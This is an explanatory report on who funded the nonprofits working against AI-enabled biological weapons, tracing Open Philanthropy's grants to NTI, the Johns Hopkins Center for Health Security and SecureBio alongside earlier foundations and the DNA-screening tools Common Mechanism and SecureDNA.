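# Who funded the nonprofits and evaluators working on AI-enabled biological weapons

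## The funders, the organisations and the question of who originated what

AI-enabled biological weapons are germs or toxins that someone makes, or makes more dangerous, with the help of artificial intelligence, for example by asking a chatbot why a virus will not grow in the laboratory. Several nonprofits try to prevent this by writing software that checks DNA orders, testing how well AI models answer questions about dangerous biology, and advising governments on rules. Most have taken money from a few donors, chiefly the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

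That makes credit hard to assign. A nonprofit that produced a safeguard may have thought of it, carried out what a funder wanted, or had the idea itself but depended on a funder to stay open. Some statements by both funders and recipients give the funder much of the credit. In a headline, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) announced that a $6 million grant from Open Philanthropy would "transform" its biosecurity mission, though a recipient's public thanks to a donor are weak evidence about who did what. Coefficient Giving (2025), explaining its new name, took credit for having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, but did not include biosecurity in that list of achievements.

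### The safeguards

Companies make DNA and RNA to order for laboratories. Synthesis screening means checking the orders and the customers before shipping. An attacker needs materials as well as know-how, as the nonprofit SecureBio points out in *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics*. A check at the DNA supplier can therefore stop someone who has already learned a good deal from a chatbot. One screening tool, the Common Mechanism, is available globally and checks both orders and customers, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis* (2023). Another, SecureDNA, began as a collaboration between academics and developers in the United States, China and Europe and now belongs to an independent Swiss foundation.

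A biological capability evaluation tests how far an AI model could help someone with biology that can be misused. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes two common methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to many models to compare the results. In a red-team exercise, people probe one model and try to get harmful help from it. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is a 322-item benchmark that measures whether a model can give practical advice on virus experiments that have gone wrong (Frontier Model Forum, *Latest from the FMF*).

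An evaluation reduces danger only when a developer acts on the score, for instance by blocking certain answers. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their risk frameworks or in model cards, the documents developers publish alongside a new model. They also concede that nobody yet knows how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

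The remaining kind of safeguard is government rules or guidance, which includes laws, conditions on research money and official advice to DNA suppliers. Nonprofits cannot issue these, but they can draft proposals, brief officials and submit comments, and officials decide what to keep. In 2024, for example, SecureBio's researchers sent recommendations on AI and biosecurity to NIST, the American standards agency, which had asked for comments under a presidential order. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* includes the submission among its publications. Credit for a rule is harder to trace than credit for software, because a finished rule seldom lists the people whose suggestions went into it.

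### The organisations

NTI is an American security nonprofit. Its biosecurity programme, NTI | bio, develops measures against biological catastrophe and encourages governments, industry and scientists to adopt them. According to NTI's *Biological*, the organisation's projects include the AIxBio Global Forum, which works on international governance of the risks arising from AI in the life sciences.

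The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studies how policy and technology can prevent or lessen epidemics and other health disasters, including accidents and deliberate attacks. D. A. Henderson, a former director of the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication programme, founded the university research centre in 1998. The centre says its money has come from philanthropies, foreign governments and American agencies (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2019).

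SecureBio develops technology and policy proposals against natural and engineered pandemics. One of its teams tests AI models and works on ways to make them safer, and another sequences genetic material in bulk to look for unknown pathogens.

NTI launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body headquartered in Geneva, on 15 February 2024 (NTI 2024). IBBIS provides the Common Mechanism. It initially focused on preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis and planned to broaden its remit later.

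The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that advises government on extreme risks from AI, extreme biological risks and risk management in general, according to Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The Centre lists some of the ideas of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited money and time, among its inspirations.

IBBIS grew out of an NTI project, and NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre worked together on an index of countries' readiness for epidemics. So questions about credit can arise between two nonprofits as easily as between a nonprofit and its funder.

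### How Open Philanthropy makes a grant

Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. Good Ventures has no staff. The couple instead worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a joint project that became Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

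Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a typical grant comes about. A staff member, the grant investigator, notices a person or an organisation, arranges a conversation, and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator looks into the work and its prospects, which takes one to three months for an ordinary grant and four to six for a complex or multi-year one. The investigator then puts a fuller case to senior leadership. If they approve it, the recommendation goes to a legal entity that holds money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which makes its own checks and pays.

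The last step rarely changes anything, so in practice the staff and their leadership choose which grants to fund. More than 99.5% of the grants that leadership conditionally approved were later funded, and most of the exceptions arose because the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

Tuna, however, chairs the boards of the two entities that employ most of the staff, and Moskovitz sits on both, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. In an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled being slower than colleagues to feel the urgency of AI safety, and stressed the value of an organisation where "the people with the deepest understanding are empowered to set direction". Her own account is limited evidence of how much the donors defer to staff, but it is a reason to be careful with the phrase "the funder", which can mean the couple who provide the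 money or the specialists who pick the grants.

The renaming took effect on 18 November 2025. Former programmes, including biosecurity, became funds that other donors can join. Good Ventures remained by far the largest source. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), put the total for 2025 at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that earlier outside money had gone mostly to global health, so the couple's share of the biosecurity grants was probably higher than their share of the total.

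### How to read a grant page

Much of the evidence on this funding comes from short web pages like Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024), which lists a grant of $4,000,000 over three years. That is about $1.3 million a year if SecureBio received it evenly, but the page has no payment schedule. Counting the whole sum as 2024 income would make SecureBio look richer that year than it was.

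The grant was awarded in November 2024, so it cannot have paid for anything SecureBio had finished by then. Earlier grants could have, and the same page links to others, including a three-year grant of $1,420,937 for biosecurity research. The funder's interest began before the award date. If the timetable for multi-year grants was the same in 2024 as it is now, the funder's staff were probably discussing the money with SecureBio by the middle of that year.

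Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio the $4 million for "general support", which means that SecureBio may spend it on any part of its work. Open Philanthropy describes that work in one sentence, which mentions new technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics but not AI. SecureBio was testing chatbots by then, and some of the money may well have gone to that, but the grant page gives no breakdown. A tally of "AI biosecurity funding" is therefore too high if it includes the full amount and probably too low if it leaves the grant out.

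A project grant pays for a stated piece of work. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Pathogen Early Warning Project* records $570,000 for a project led by Jeff Kaufman. It notes that the amount changed in October 2024 but does not give the earlier figure. Some awards combine project funding with general support. A list of biosecurity grants includes $6,530,000 from Open Philanthropy to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security think tank, under the title "Biosecurity Fellowships, Policy, and General Operations". In regranting, a funder gives money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. Coefficient Giving has paid for regranting by Blueprint Biosecurity, a biosecurity nonprofit, and groups funded this way may never appear in Coefficient's own records.

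The "focus area" on each page is the funder's own label for the grant. Open Philanthropy lists the $4 million grant under biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, but it lists a different grant to SecureBio, for work on AI models and dual-use biology, under potential risks from advanced AI. Searching only the biosecurity grants can therefore miss those that concern chatbots.

The page also does not identify who first proposed the work or which legal entity paid, which is why the verb is "recommended". It does not list other funders or SecureBio's total income, so a reader cannot work out what share of the budget Open Philanthropy covered. Investigators and leadership sometimes revise a proposal substantially before approving it, by narrowing its focus or adding money for a new hire, but the page does not show such changes. It does not report results either. Coefficient does not ask for written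 reports by default, although its investigators commonly check in with grantees about every six months.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages are insiders' accounts. *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that communications staff drafted each page, the grant investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. Open Philanthropy did not publish a few grants, for reasons of safety, privacy or impact. The summaries stop in mid-2025. For later awards, Coefficient Giving promises in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to list the vast majority in its database, but without the paragraph of description.

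### Three meanings of "originating actor"

Suppose a village gets a footbridge over the stream beside its school. A retired teacher proposed it in a letter to the parish newsletter. A council engineer chose the spot and the timber, and made the deck wide enough for a wheelchair. A shopkeeper paid for it. The farmer who owns the far bank gave permission, which was needed because there was nowhere else to cross.

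Who originated the bridge depends on what "originated" means. If it means having the idea, the teacher did. If it means direction, or choosing exactly what to build, the engineer did. Necessity is a separate test, which a party meets if there would be no bridge without them. The farmer meets it, but the teacher may not, since parents had complained about the stream for years and somebody else would soon have written the letter.

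The shopkeeper's role depends on facts that won't be on the bridge's plaque. If the council had money set aside for the following year, the gift meant the bridge was built a year earlier. If the council had none, the shopkeeper was as necessary as the farmer. If the shopkeeper gave the money only on condition that the bridge be built of timber, the shopkeeper also provided some of the direction. Paying for something does not by itself make anyone its originator in any of these senses, but people who pay are often originators in one of them.

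Several parties can be necessary to the same project, so proving that a funder was indispensable would not refute the nonprofit's claim to have originated it. And if two donors were each ready to pay for the project, neither was necessary.

Real cases are at least as complicated. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell were already funding work on lead poisoning when a donor, who had settled on lead independently, suggested a pooled fund. Twelve partners then committed over $125 million. This is Coefficient's own account, and even there it shares credit for the idea with the donor.

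Each meaning requires different evidence. For the idea, the evidence is the earliest dated proposal and whether it came before or after the funder's first contact with its author. For direction, the evidence is any sign that the funder specified the work. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call, *Request for Proposals Biosecurity*, names synthesis screening and misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests to an AI model, as things the funder wants to pay for. That call can steer only later work. In an older post on its methods, Open Philanthropy said it largely preferred grants that rest mainly on confidence in the people involved, with heavy deference to them on the details of their plans. Under such a grant, most of the direction stays with the nonprofit.

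Coefficient's staff find most of its grantees themselves, and a funder that picks two groups out of ten shapes the field even if it doesn't edit anyone's plan. How much that selection counts as "direction" depends partly on the definition, so people who agree on all the dates and amounts could still disagree.

Necessity is the hardest of the three to document because it depends on what other donors would have done. The best evidence for that is the applications they turned down or never received, which no public database records.

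## Earlier foundations and the arrival of Open Philanthropy, to 2019

Several American foundations began funding work on biological threats around 2000, before Open Philanthropy did, and most had stopped by about 2010. A foundation rarely gave more than a few million dollars a year, mostly for work such as policy studies, training, and meetings between scientists and officials. The US government spent far more. *Biosecurity*, an early survey of the field by Open Philanthropy, cites an estimate by researchers at the Hopkins centre that federal spending on civilian biosecurity was about $5.6 billion in 2012. Most of that went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as general disaster preparedness, and only $478 million went to programmes that dealt with biosecurity alone.

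### Ted Turner's money and NTI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) started with one donor, Ted Turner, the founder of CNN. In 2000 he watched a television report on the thousands of nuclear weapons still deployed after the Cold War, then telephoned Sam Nunn, a former senator, and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary, according to NTI's *The Legacy of Ted Turner*. A six-month study then examined whether a private body could make any difference. On 8 January 2001 Turner and Nunn announced NTI, with $250 million to spend over five years, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001).

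It is unclear how much of this Turner intended for biology. The Disarmament Diplomacy report is entirely about nuclear weapons. Twenty years later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI at 20* (2021) included biological and chemical weapons in the founding mission, and quoted Nunn mentioning "other weapons of mass destruction" at the launch. Biology was probably part of the remit from the start, but a much lower priority than nuclear weapons.

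Turner had made his pledge in AOL shares. NTI planned to work as an ordinary grantmaker, spend the money and close after five years, and it committed about $35 million in its first year, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011). By October 2002 the shares had lost nearly 80% of their value and NTI was short of cash. AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2002) reported Buffett's pledge of $2.5 million that month and quoted Nunn as saying that until then "we have basically been using Ted's money".

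Turner was indispensable to NTI's first two years, but his gift could not have kept it open for the next fifteen. Curtis later recalled that NTI would have had to wind down without other donors. It found several, including Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation that gave nearly $4 million between 2004 and 2011, and Buffett, who pledged $50 million towards an international bank of nuclear fuel. These gifts were mainly for nuclear projects and did little for the biological side. Turner wanted NTI to aim at abolishing nuclear weapons straight away, but Nunn steered it towards smaller practical steps.

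NTI's biological work in this period included CORDS, which connects regional disease-surveillance networks in places such as East Africa and the Mekong Basin. The Rockefeller Foundation, the Gates Foundation and the Skoll Global Threats Fund shared the cost. NTI commissioned the Hopkins centre, which then belonged to a Pittsburgh hospital system, to write CORDS's strategic plan and bylaws, which the CORDS steering committee adopted in April 2011, according to the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011). So NTI was paying the Hopkins centre several years before Open Philanthropy began to fund them both.

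### The Sloan Foundation

The most important private funder before Open Philanthropy was the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Its biosecurity programme ran from 2000 to 2010 and spent $44.1 million, by the foundation's own account. The programme began before the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that reached American newsrooms and Senate offices soon afterwards.

Paula Olsiewski, a programme director at Sloan, told two GiveWell researchers that Sloan studied the field, picked out possible grantees, and invited proposals from a small number of people and organisations (GiveWell, *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013*, 2013). Open Philanthropy's staff would later find most of their grantees in a similar way. Sloan typically funded a subject for ten years and then moved on, so it probably did not end the programme in 2010 out of disappointment with the results.

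One of Sloan's main grantees was the centre that D. A. Henderson had founded at Johns Hopkins in 1998, which had left the university by then. Russo reported in *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center* that Henderson, fellow leaders Thomas Inglesby and Tara O'Toole, and about 20 staff moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital system, in November 2003. UPMC promised $12 million to support the new Center for Biosecurity until it could fund itself through grants, and expected the researchers to bring about $5 million in grants with them, according to the University Times, the University of Pittsburgh's newspaper.

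Sloan now says it "underwrote" this centre, but the centre's 2010–2011 report gave UPMC more of the credit, describing the work as impossible without UPMC's leadership and generosity. In the same report Inglesby, by then the director, thanked both UPMC and Sloan. Neither the centre nor either funder has published the total Sloan gave, so the two funders cannot be ranked by amount. Henderson founded the centre two years before Sloan's programme began, so the idea for it cannot have come from Sloan.

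Sloan also funded work on the trade in made-to-order DNA. The genetic sequences of viruses such as smallpox are public, and Olsiewski told GiveWell that Sloan had worked to stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses by mail. In slides for a National Academies meeting, Olsiewski (2009) listed two grants from this work, including one to the National Academy of Sciences in 2001. It paid for what became known as the Fink report, on the misuse of biotechnology and the kinds of experiment that are potentially dangerous.

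The other, in 2005, paid for a study of synthetic genomics, the construction of long stretches of DNA, up to whole genomes, from chemical ingredients. Sloan gave $570,060 to a team from the J. Craig Venter Institute (a genomics laboratory), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Venter Institute's *Major New Policy Study Will Explore Risks, Benefits of Synthetic Genomics*. The team worked for 20 months with a core group of 14 experts and released *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance* in October 2007, according to the institute's *New Policy Report Outlines Options for Governance of Synthetic Genomics* (2007). Sloan thus funded work on the risks of synthetic DNA about a decade before Open Philanthropy's first large biosecurity grants.

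Olsiewski thought that Sloan was partly responsible for the US government's guidance on sales of dangerous DNA. She had an interest in saying so, but the claim is modest and fits the dates. Sloan makes a bolder claim on its website, where it presents the rise in federal biodefence spending, by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010, as a sign of the programme's success. The anthrax letters are a much more likely cause of most of that increase. Olsiewski herself told GiveWell that such an attack raises public awareness and encourages politicians to act, and that the pressure fades when several years pass without another.

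### The foundations that left

Carnegie Corporation added a programme on biological weapons to its work on weapons of mass destruction after Vartan Gregorian became president in 1997. Sam Nunn, later of NTI, was the trustee who argued most strongly for it. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, has no system of inspections, and Carnegie's first grants, in 2000, paid for research and advice to help diplomats agree on one.

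After the United States refused to support the inspection text in 2001, Carnegie turned to scientists. It paid universities and other bodies to teach biologists how others might misuse their research and to bring them together with security specialists. One grant went to the University of California, Berkeley, to train researchers in synthetic biology. Carnegie had spent over $11.5 million by early 2009, when the programme was winding down, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Crafting Strategies to Control Biological Weapons* (2009).

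The MacArthur Foundation had also funded biosecurity but stopped by 2013, according to Olsiewski. Ford Foundation's *University of Maryland Foundation* records a $155,000 grant, approved in February 2009, for an oversight system for research on dangerous pathogens. Rockefeller's $21 million programme on disease surveillance ended in 2011. Sloan stayed partly involved through its separate programme on synthetic biology, which began in 2005, continued after 2010 and included some work on research that others could misuse.

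### Open Philanthropy studies the field

The GiveWell researchers who interviewed Olsiewski were Josh Rosenberg and Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive. They were working on what Open Philanthropy called a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a subject to decide whether it deserved a longer one. The investigation relied mainly on four conversations in 2013. Besides Olsiewski, they spoke to Jennifer Olsen of the Skoll Global Threats Fund, Michael Osterholm, who ran an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, and Inglesby, whose centre received Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grant three years later. Olsiewski had recommended Osterholm and Inglesby.

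The resulting survey found very little private money. The researchers knew of only one foundation with a programme dedicated to biosecurity, the Skoll fund, which appeared to have spent about $1.5 million on the subject in 2011. The finding was probably right, since Carnegie's own account and the dates of Sloan's programme support it, although people who depend on grants have reason to describe their field as short of them.

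In the survey, Open Philanthropy said it had no strong sense of the options for a new donor, and called its own research "rather cursory". It guessed that advocacy would bring the best returns, because governments already spent so much. Its list of possibilities included better disease surveillance, stricter oversight of dual-use research (legitimate science that could also help someone cause harm), new vaccines and larger stockpiles of medicines. The government or the people Open Philanthropy had interviewed were already working on most of these.

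The grants began a few years later. Jaime Yassif, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, handled the early ones. One, of $1.3 million, went to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former senior officials. In the Potomac Institute's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense Receives $1.3 Million Grant*, the panel's co-chair, Tom Ridge, described the grant as a way to press the government to adopt the national plan the panel had already written. Another, of $3.5 million, went to a global health centre at Georgetown University in March 2017, according to Infection Control Today's *Georgetown Global Health Center Receives $3.5 Million Grant for Biosecurity* (2017).

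### The $16 million grant to the Hopkins centre

Open Philanthropy gave the Hopkins centre a first grant in October 2016 and a much larger one, $16 million over three years, in January 2017. The centre had just left UPMC and returned to Johns Hopkins University. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the second grant at unusual length in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), because the grant was its largest in biosecurity until then.

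Open Philanthropy thought hardly anyone in the field was working explicitly on global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could do enormous damage worldwide, such as a pandemic far worse than that of 1918. It also saw little independent policy research and advocacy on biosecurity of any kind. It believed the centre could help with both but depended too much on government contracts. As a result, the centre's senior staff spent a great deal of time raising money and managing grants, and the centre was less free to choose its own projects or criticise officials.

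The Center for Health Security's *Annual Report* (2016) gives some support to the point about dependence. Seven of the 15 funders it lists are American federal bodies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and parts of the departments of defence and homeland security. The others include Sloan, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and UPMC. The list does not include amounts, so it does not show how much of the centre's income came from government.

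Open Philanthropy expected the grant to raise the centre's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The grant itself was worth about $5.3 million a year, so only around half of it would add to the centre's spending. The rest would replace other income. Open Philanthropy set out roughly where each year's money would go:

- About $1.5 million would buy staff time, so that people could stop taking on projects they considered less important.
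- About $1.3 million would replace part of the unrestricted money that UPMC had been giving.
- Between $1 million and $1.3 million would pay for new staff, including analysts and a communications director.
- Between $1.2 million and $1.5 million would cover the direct costs of projects.

Open Philanthropy intended the replacement because it wanted the centre to need fewer government contracts. A grant that only paid for additional projects would not have achieved that. The centre had existed for 18 years and had a budget of several million dollars, so it would very likely have survived without Open Philanthropy, though probably with fewer staff and less choice over its work.

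Open Philanthropy recorded several doubts. It had not exhaustively reviewed the centre's publications or fully checked its influence on policy. It thought that influence had been strong in the late 1990s and early 2000s but saw "less clear evidence" of it in recent years. It attributed the decline to tight funding, reliance on government contracts, and officials' waning interest in biosecurity. A grant could help with the first two but not the third, and Open Philanthropy did not discuss how much each had mattered. It also noted that some work on catastrophic risks might be controversial and that rapid growth can cause trouble for any organisation. The centre's staff read all this before publication, so Open Philanthropy may have left out blunter doubts.

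Open Philanthropy's remaining doubt was that the centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than it did, and so might choose different projects from those Open Philanthropy would have liked. It was not particularly worried, because it planned to work with the centre on deciding which projects came first.

Open Philanthropy mostly backed an agenda that already existed. The money was mostly unrestricted, the centre drew up the list of proposed projects, and about two-thirds of the centre's funding and staff time would go to its usual work on health security and preparedness. The remaining third was for catastrophic risks, where the funder had more influence. It had identified the gap and named the subject in the grant's title, and it intended to comment on the choice of projects. There is no record of how much those comments changed. The published reasons for the grant do not mention AI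 or the screening of DNA orders.

In September 2019 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security for another three years. Good Ventures' *CHS* lists the originally announced sum of $19.5 million, while Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* gives $20,192,755, after an unexplained update in July 2022. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was the grant investigator. This time Open Philanthropy published almost no reasoning. The centre would continue its policy research, keep building its communications and advocacy, and run the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a programme for people entering the field.

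### The grants to NTI

Elizabeth Cameron, a former senior director for global health security and biodefence on the White House National Security Council staff, joined NTI in March 2017 to lead its biosecurity programme. Seven months later Open Philanthropy awarded the programme $6 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* gives the main reasons as confidence in Cameron and NTI's record of getting foreign governments to act on nuclear security.

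Of the $6 million, about $2.1 million was for staff, $2.65 million for direct project costs and $500,000 for overheads. The planned projects included biosecurity work in China, international norms for dual-use research, and new ideas for detecting outbreaks. NTI could spend the remaining $750,000 on ideas that came up during the three years.

Here too, the funder cared more about catastrophic risks than NTI did, and it expected only "a moderate level of engagement" with them from NTI. Its main reservation was that NTI's work might be delayed, because the plans were ambitious and NTI still had to hire people to carry them out.

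Open Philanthropy also recorded its impression that NTI was unlikely to get substantial general support for biosecurity from anyone else during those three years, though other donors would probably pay for particular projects. This was the prospective funder's own prediction, and nobody tested it. But it fits the history, since Sloan, Carnegie and MacArthur had all left and NTI's own large donors had mostly paid for nuclear work.

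Open Philanthropy gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative more money in July 2018 for the Global Health Security Index, a joint project with the Hopkins centre that rates countries' readiness for epidemics. In November 2018 Open Philanthropy added $1,904,942 over three years for projects on catastrophic biological risks. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative* lists purposes including strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and using international dialogues to reduce the threat from states.

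Open Philanthropy's 2017 and 2019 grants to the Hopkins centre and its October 2017 and November 2018 grants to NTI total $44.1 million, committed in less than three years. Sloan's whole programme spent the same amount over ten years, although inflation makes Sloan's dollars worth somewhat more. Sloan's money went to many organisations, from Interpol to the World Health Organization.

### Jaime Yassif's move

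Open Philanthropy's high opinion of the Hopkins centre was based largely on Yassif's, and she held the conversations with the centre's leaders before the $16 million award. She was also the named investigator for the $6 million grant to NTI. She met several times with Cameron and Deborah Rosenblum, NTI's executive vice president, and commented on NTI's proposed budget and its notes on each project.

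Yassif then went to work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which announced the $1.9 million grant and her appointment as a senior fellow together in *NTI Receives Grant to Further Efforts to Counter Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. She was to work under Cameron, whose programme she had assessed a year earlier, on new projects that the grant paid for. NTI did not say whether the grant also covered her salary. Neither NTI's announcement nor Good Ventures' entry names the person who investigated the 2018 grant or gives the date Yassif left Open Philanthropy.

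## The pandemic, DNA screening tools and the collapse of FTX, 2020 to 2022

In February 2020, a few weeks before the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, Open Philanthropy awarded $8 million over three years to NTI's biosecurity programme. The award was probably not a response to the virus, since Open Philanthropy usually takes several months to investigate a multi-year grant.

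Over the next three years NTI and a group around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each developed software for checking DNA orders. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX became a large new donor to the field, but went bankrupt within nine months of opening its main fund.

### More money for NTI and Johns Hopkins

Open Philanthropy gave the $8 million to the biosecurity programme as a whole. It mentioned catastrophic risks and pandemic preparedness but no particular project. It revised the amount in August 2020 and again in January 2021. Good Ventures lists the same grant as $7,000,045, and neither organisation explains the difference.

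Even the higher figure, about $2.7 million a year, was barely more than the roughly $2.6 million a year that Open Philanthropy's October 2017 and November 2018 grants to NTI had together provided.

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy added $500,000 for NTI's work on Covid-19. NTI could spend it on COVID Local, an online tool for local decision-makers, on helping low-income countries respond, or on other activities, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support (May 2020)*. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded NTI another $1.25 million over two years. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Reduction (2021)* describes that grant as support for work on catastrophic risks, such as urging governments to give them priority. About 5% of the $9.75 million that Open Philanthropy awarded NTI in 2020 and 2021 was specifically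 for the pandemic.

Open Philanthropy also gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security a grant in February 2020, and later awarded it $3,908,161 over three years for its doctoral programme. Open Philanthropy says the later grant paid for scholarships for PhD students planning careers related to biosecurity, and for some final projects by students on a professional doctorate in public health. Such funding is hard to connect to any safeguard, because the students may do their most useful work years later and for a different employer.

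### How NTI paid for the Common Mechanism

Many DNA companies already checked their orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have an estimated 80% of the world market, so NTI thought that about one order in five probably went unchecked. DNA was getting cheaper, which made the fixed cost of checking harder for the companies that did it to bear.

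In 2020 a working group that NTI had organised with the World Economic Forum proposed a shared screening tool and a new international body to look after it. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) report in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that NTI set up a consortium of experts later in 2020, which guided the tool's design until 2023. The tool, called the Common Mechanism, is a free program that any DNA company can run.

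The program puts an order through up to three checks:

- It looks for genes that help cause disease or make toxins, and for variants of those genes, using a database drawn from public sources.
- It finds the organism whose DNA most resembles the order and looks up whether governments restrict that organism.
- If the organism is restricted but is not a virus, the program clears genes with harmless functions, such as those that cells need to stay alive.

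Staff at the company can then review any order the program flags. Because the program runs on the company's own computers, outsiders do not see customers' designs, which are often trade secrets. The developers published the code and the database so that people in any country could inspect them. They limited the database to organisms and toxins on official control lists, and they admit that this covers only a fraction of the sequences that someone could misuse.

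Open Philanthropy probably paid for a good part of this work, although its descriptions of the 2020 and 2021 NTI grants do not mention DNA screening. The $8 million supported NTI's whole biosecurity programme for three years from early 2020, almost exactly the period when NTI and its consortium designed the tool. Open Philanthropy listed "efforts to safeguard gene synthesis globally" among the purposes of its next large grant, in 2023. The share of the cost it covered is unknown, and other donors to NTI may have contributed.

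IBBIS, the body that now runs the Common Mechanism, gives a similar account in an appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations. NTI "incubated" the tool, and an unrestricted grant to IBBIS then supported it. IBBIS has never received money specifically for the software. NTI had planned to launch IBBIS in late 2022 but did so more than a year later.

If Open Philanthropy did pay for the tool through general support for the programme, it had little formal say over the design, though it may have had some informal influence. Jaime Yassif, who had assessed NTI for Open Philanthropy before joining NTI, co-wrote the paper by Wheeler and colleagues. The consortium also included people from philanthropy, as well as industry, universities and international organisations. The paper does not identify the philanthropies or describe what their representatives contributed.

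An international screening tool needed money from elsewhere, because industry and government were unlikely to have built one. The industry consortium had no full-time employees and no money to maintain its own database of pathogens. The US government had invested heavily in screening tools, partly through its intelligence agencies, but few people outside the country could get them, and the secrecy made foreign companies and officials less likely to trust them.

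### The cryptographic project at MIT

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, worked with cryptographers on a different design, which became SecureDNA. The Common Mechanism protects customers' privacy but has a public list of hazards. Esvelt's group wanted to keep the list secret too, so that scientists could add a newly discovered threat without announcing that it was dangerous.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain how the system screens orders privately in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short pieces and scrambles each one with the help of a secret key. Several servers each hold part of the key, so someone who breaks into only one of them can't use it. Another computer holds the list of hazards, scrambled with the same key, and looks for matches. The company learns whether it should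 fill the order but can't read the list, and the list's operators can't read the order.

The group tested the system on about 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. More than 99% of the sequences passed. The researchers checked the refusals by hand and found that every refused gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one.

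Open Philanthropy awarded the Media Lab $890,000 over three years for research on secure screening, with Snyder-Beattie as the investigator. The grant also covered researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, Northeastern University in Boston and the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. About $300,000 a year between four institutions was enough for a few junior researchers but not for the whole project. The 2024 paper has 30 authors, including several full-time developers at the SecureDNA Foundation.

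Other donors made up at least some of the difference. Baum and colleagues thank four:

- Open Philanthropy, for money to MIT, Aarhus and SecureBio, the nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded.
- Effective Giving, for money to MIT and SecureBio.
- The Aphorism Foundation, also for money to MIT and SecureBio.
- An anonymous philanthropist from mainland China, for money to Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The developers do not say how much each donor gave, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy was the largest donor. They took no government money, to "preserve international neutrality", so a government grant would not have replaced private donations, at least in the form the developers wanted. But because there were several private donors, it is harder to argue that any one was indispensable.

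Most of SecureDNA's cost was paying people. The authors estimate that $50,000 of hardware would let it screen all the DNA synthesized worldwide for the next five years. But the system had no income from users, because its developers had decided to give it away.

The paper credits Esvelt, Dana Gretton, Leonard Foner, and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ronald Rivest with conceiving the study. None of them worked for a funder. The paper also states that the funders had no role in designing the study or writing it up. Such statements are routine in scientific papers, and this one does not explain how the donors came to choose the project. But there is no sign that Open Philanthropy or anyone else commissioned the design.

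### Effective Giving, Jaan Tallinn and the Good Forever Foundation

Effective Giving, based in the Netherlands, advises wealthy donors and makes grants on their behalf. It was becoming a specialist funder, and by 2023 it employed a biosecurity programme officer, Joshua Monrad. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* lists him as an outside reviewer. Effective Giving's support for Esvelt's work is the clearest evidence that it was involved in DNA screening before 2023.

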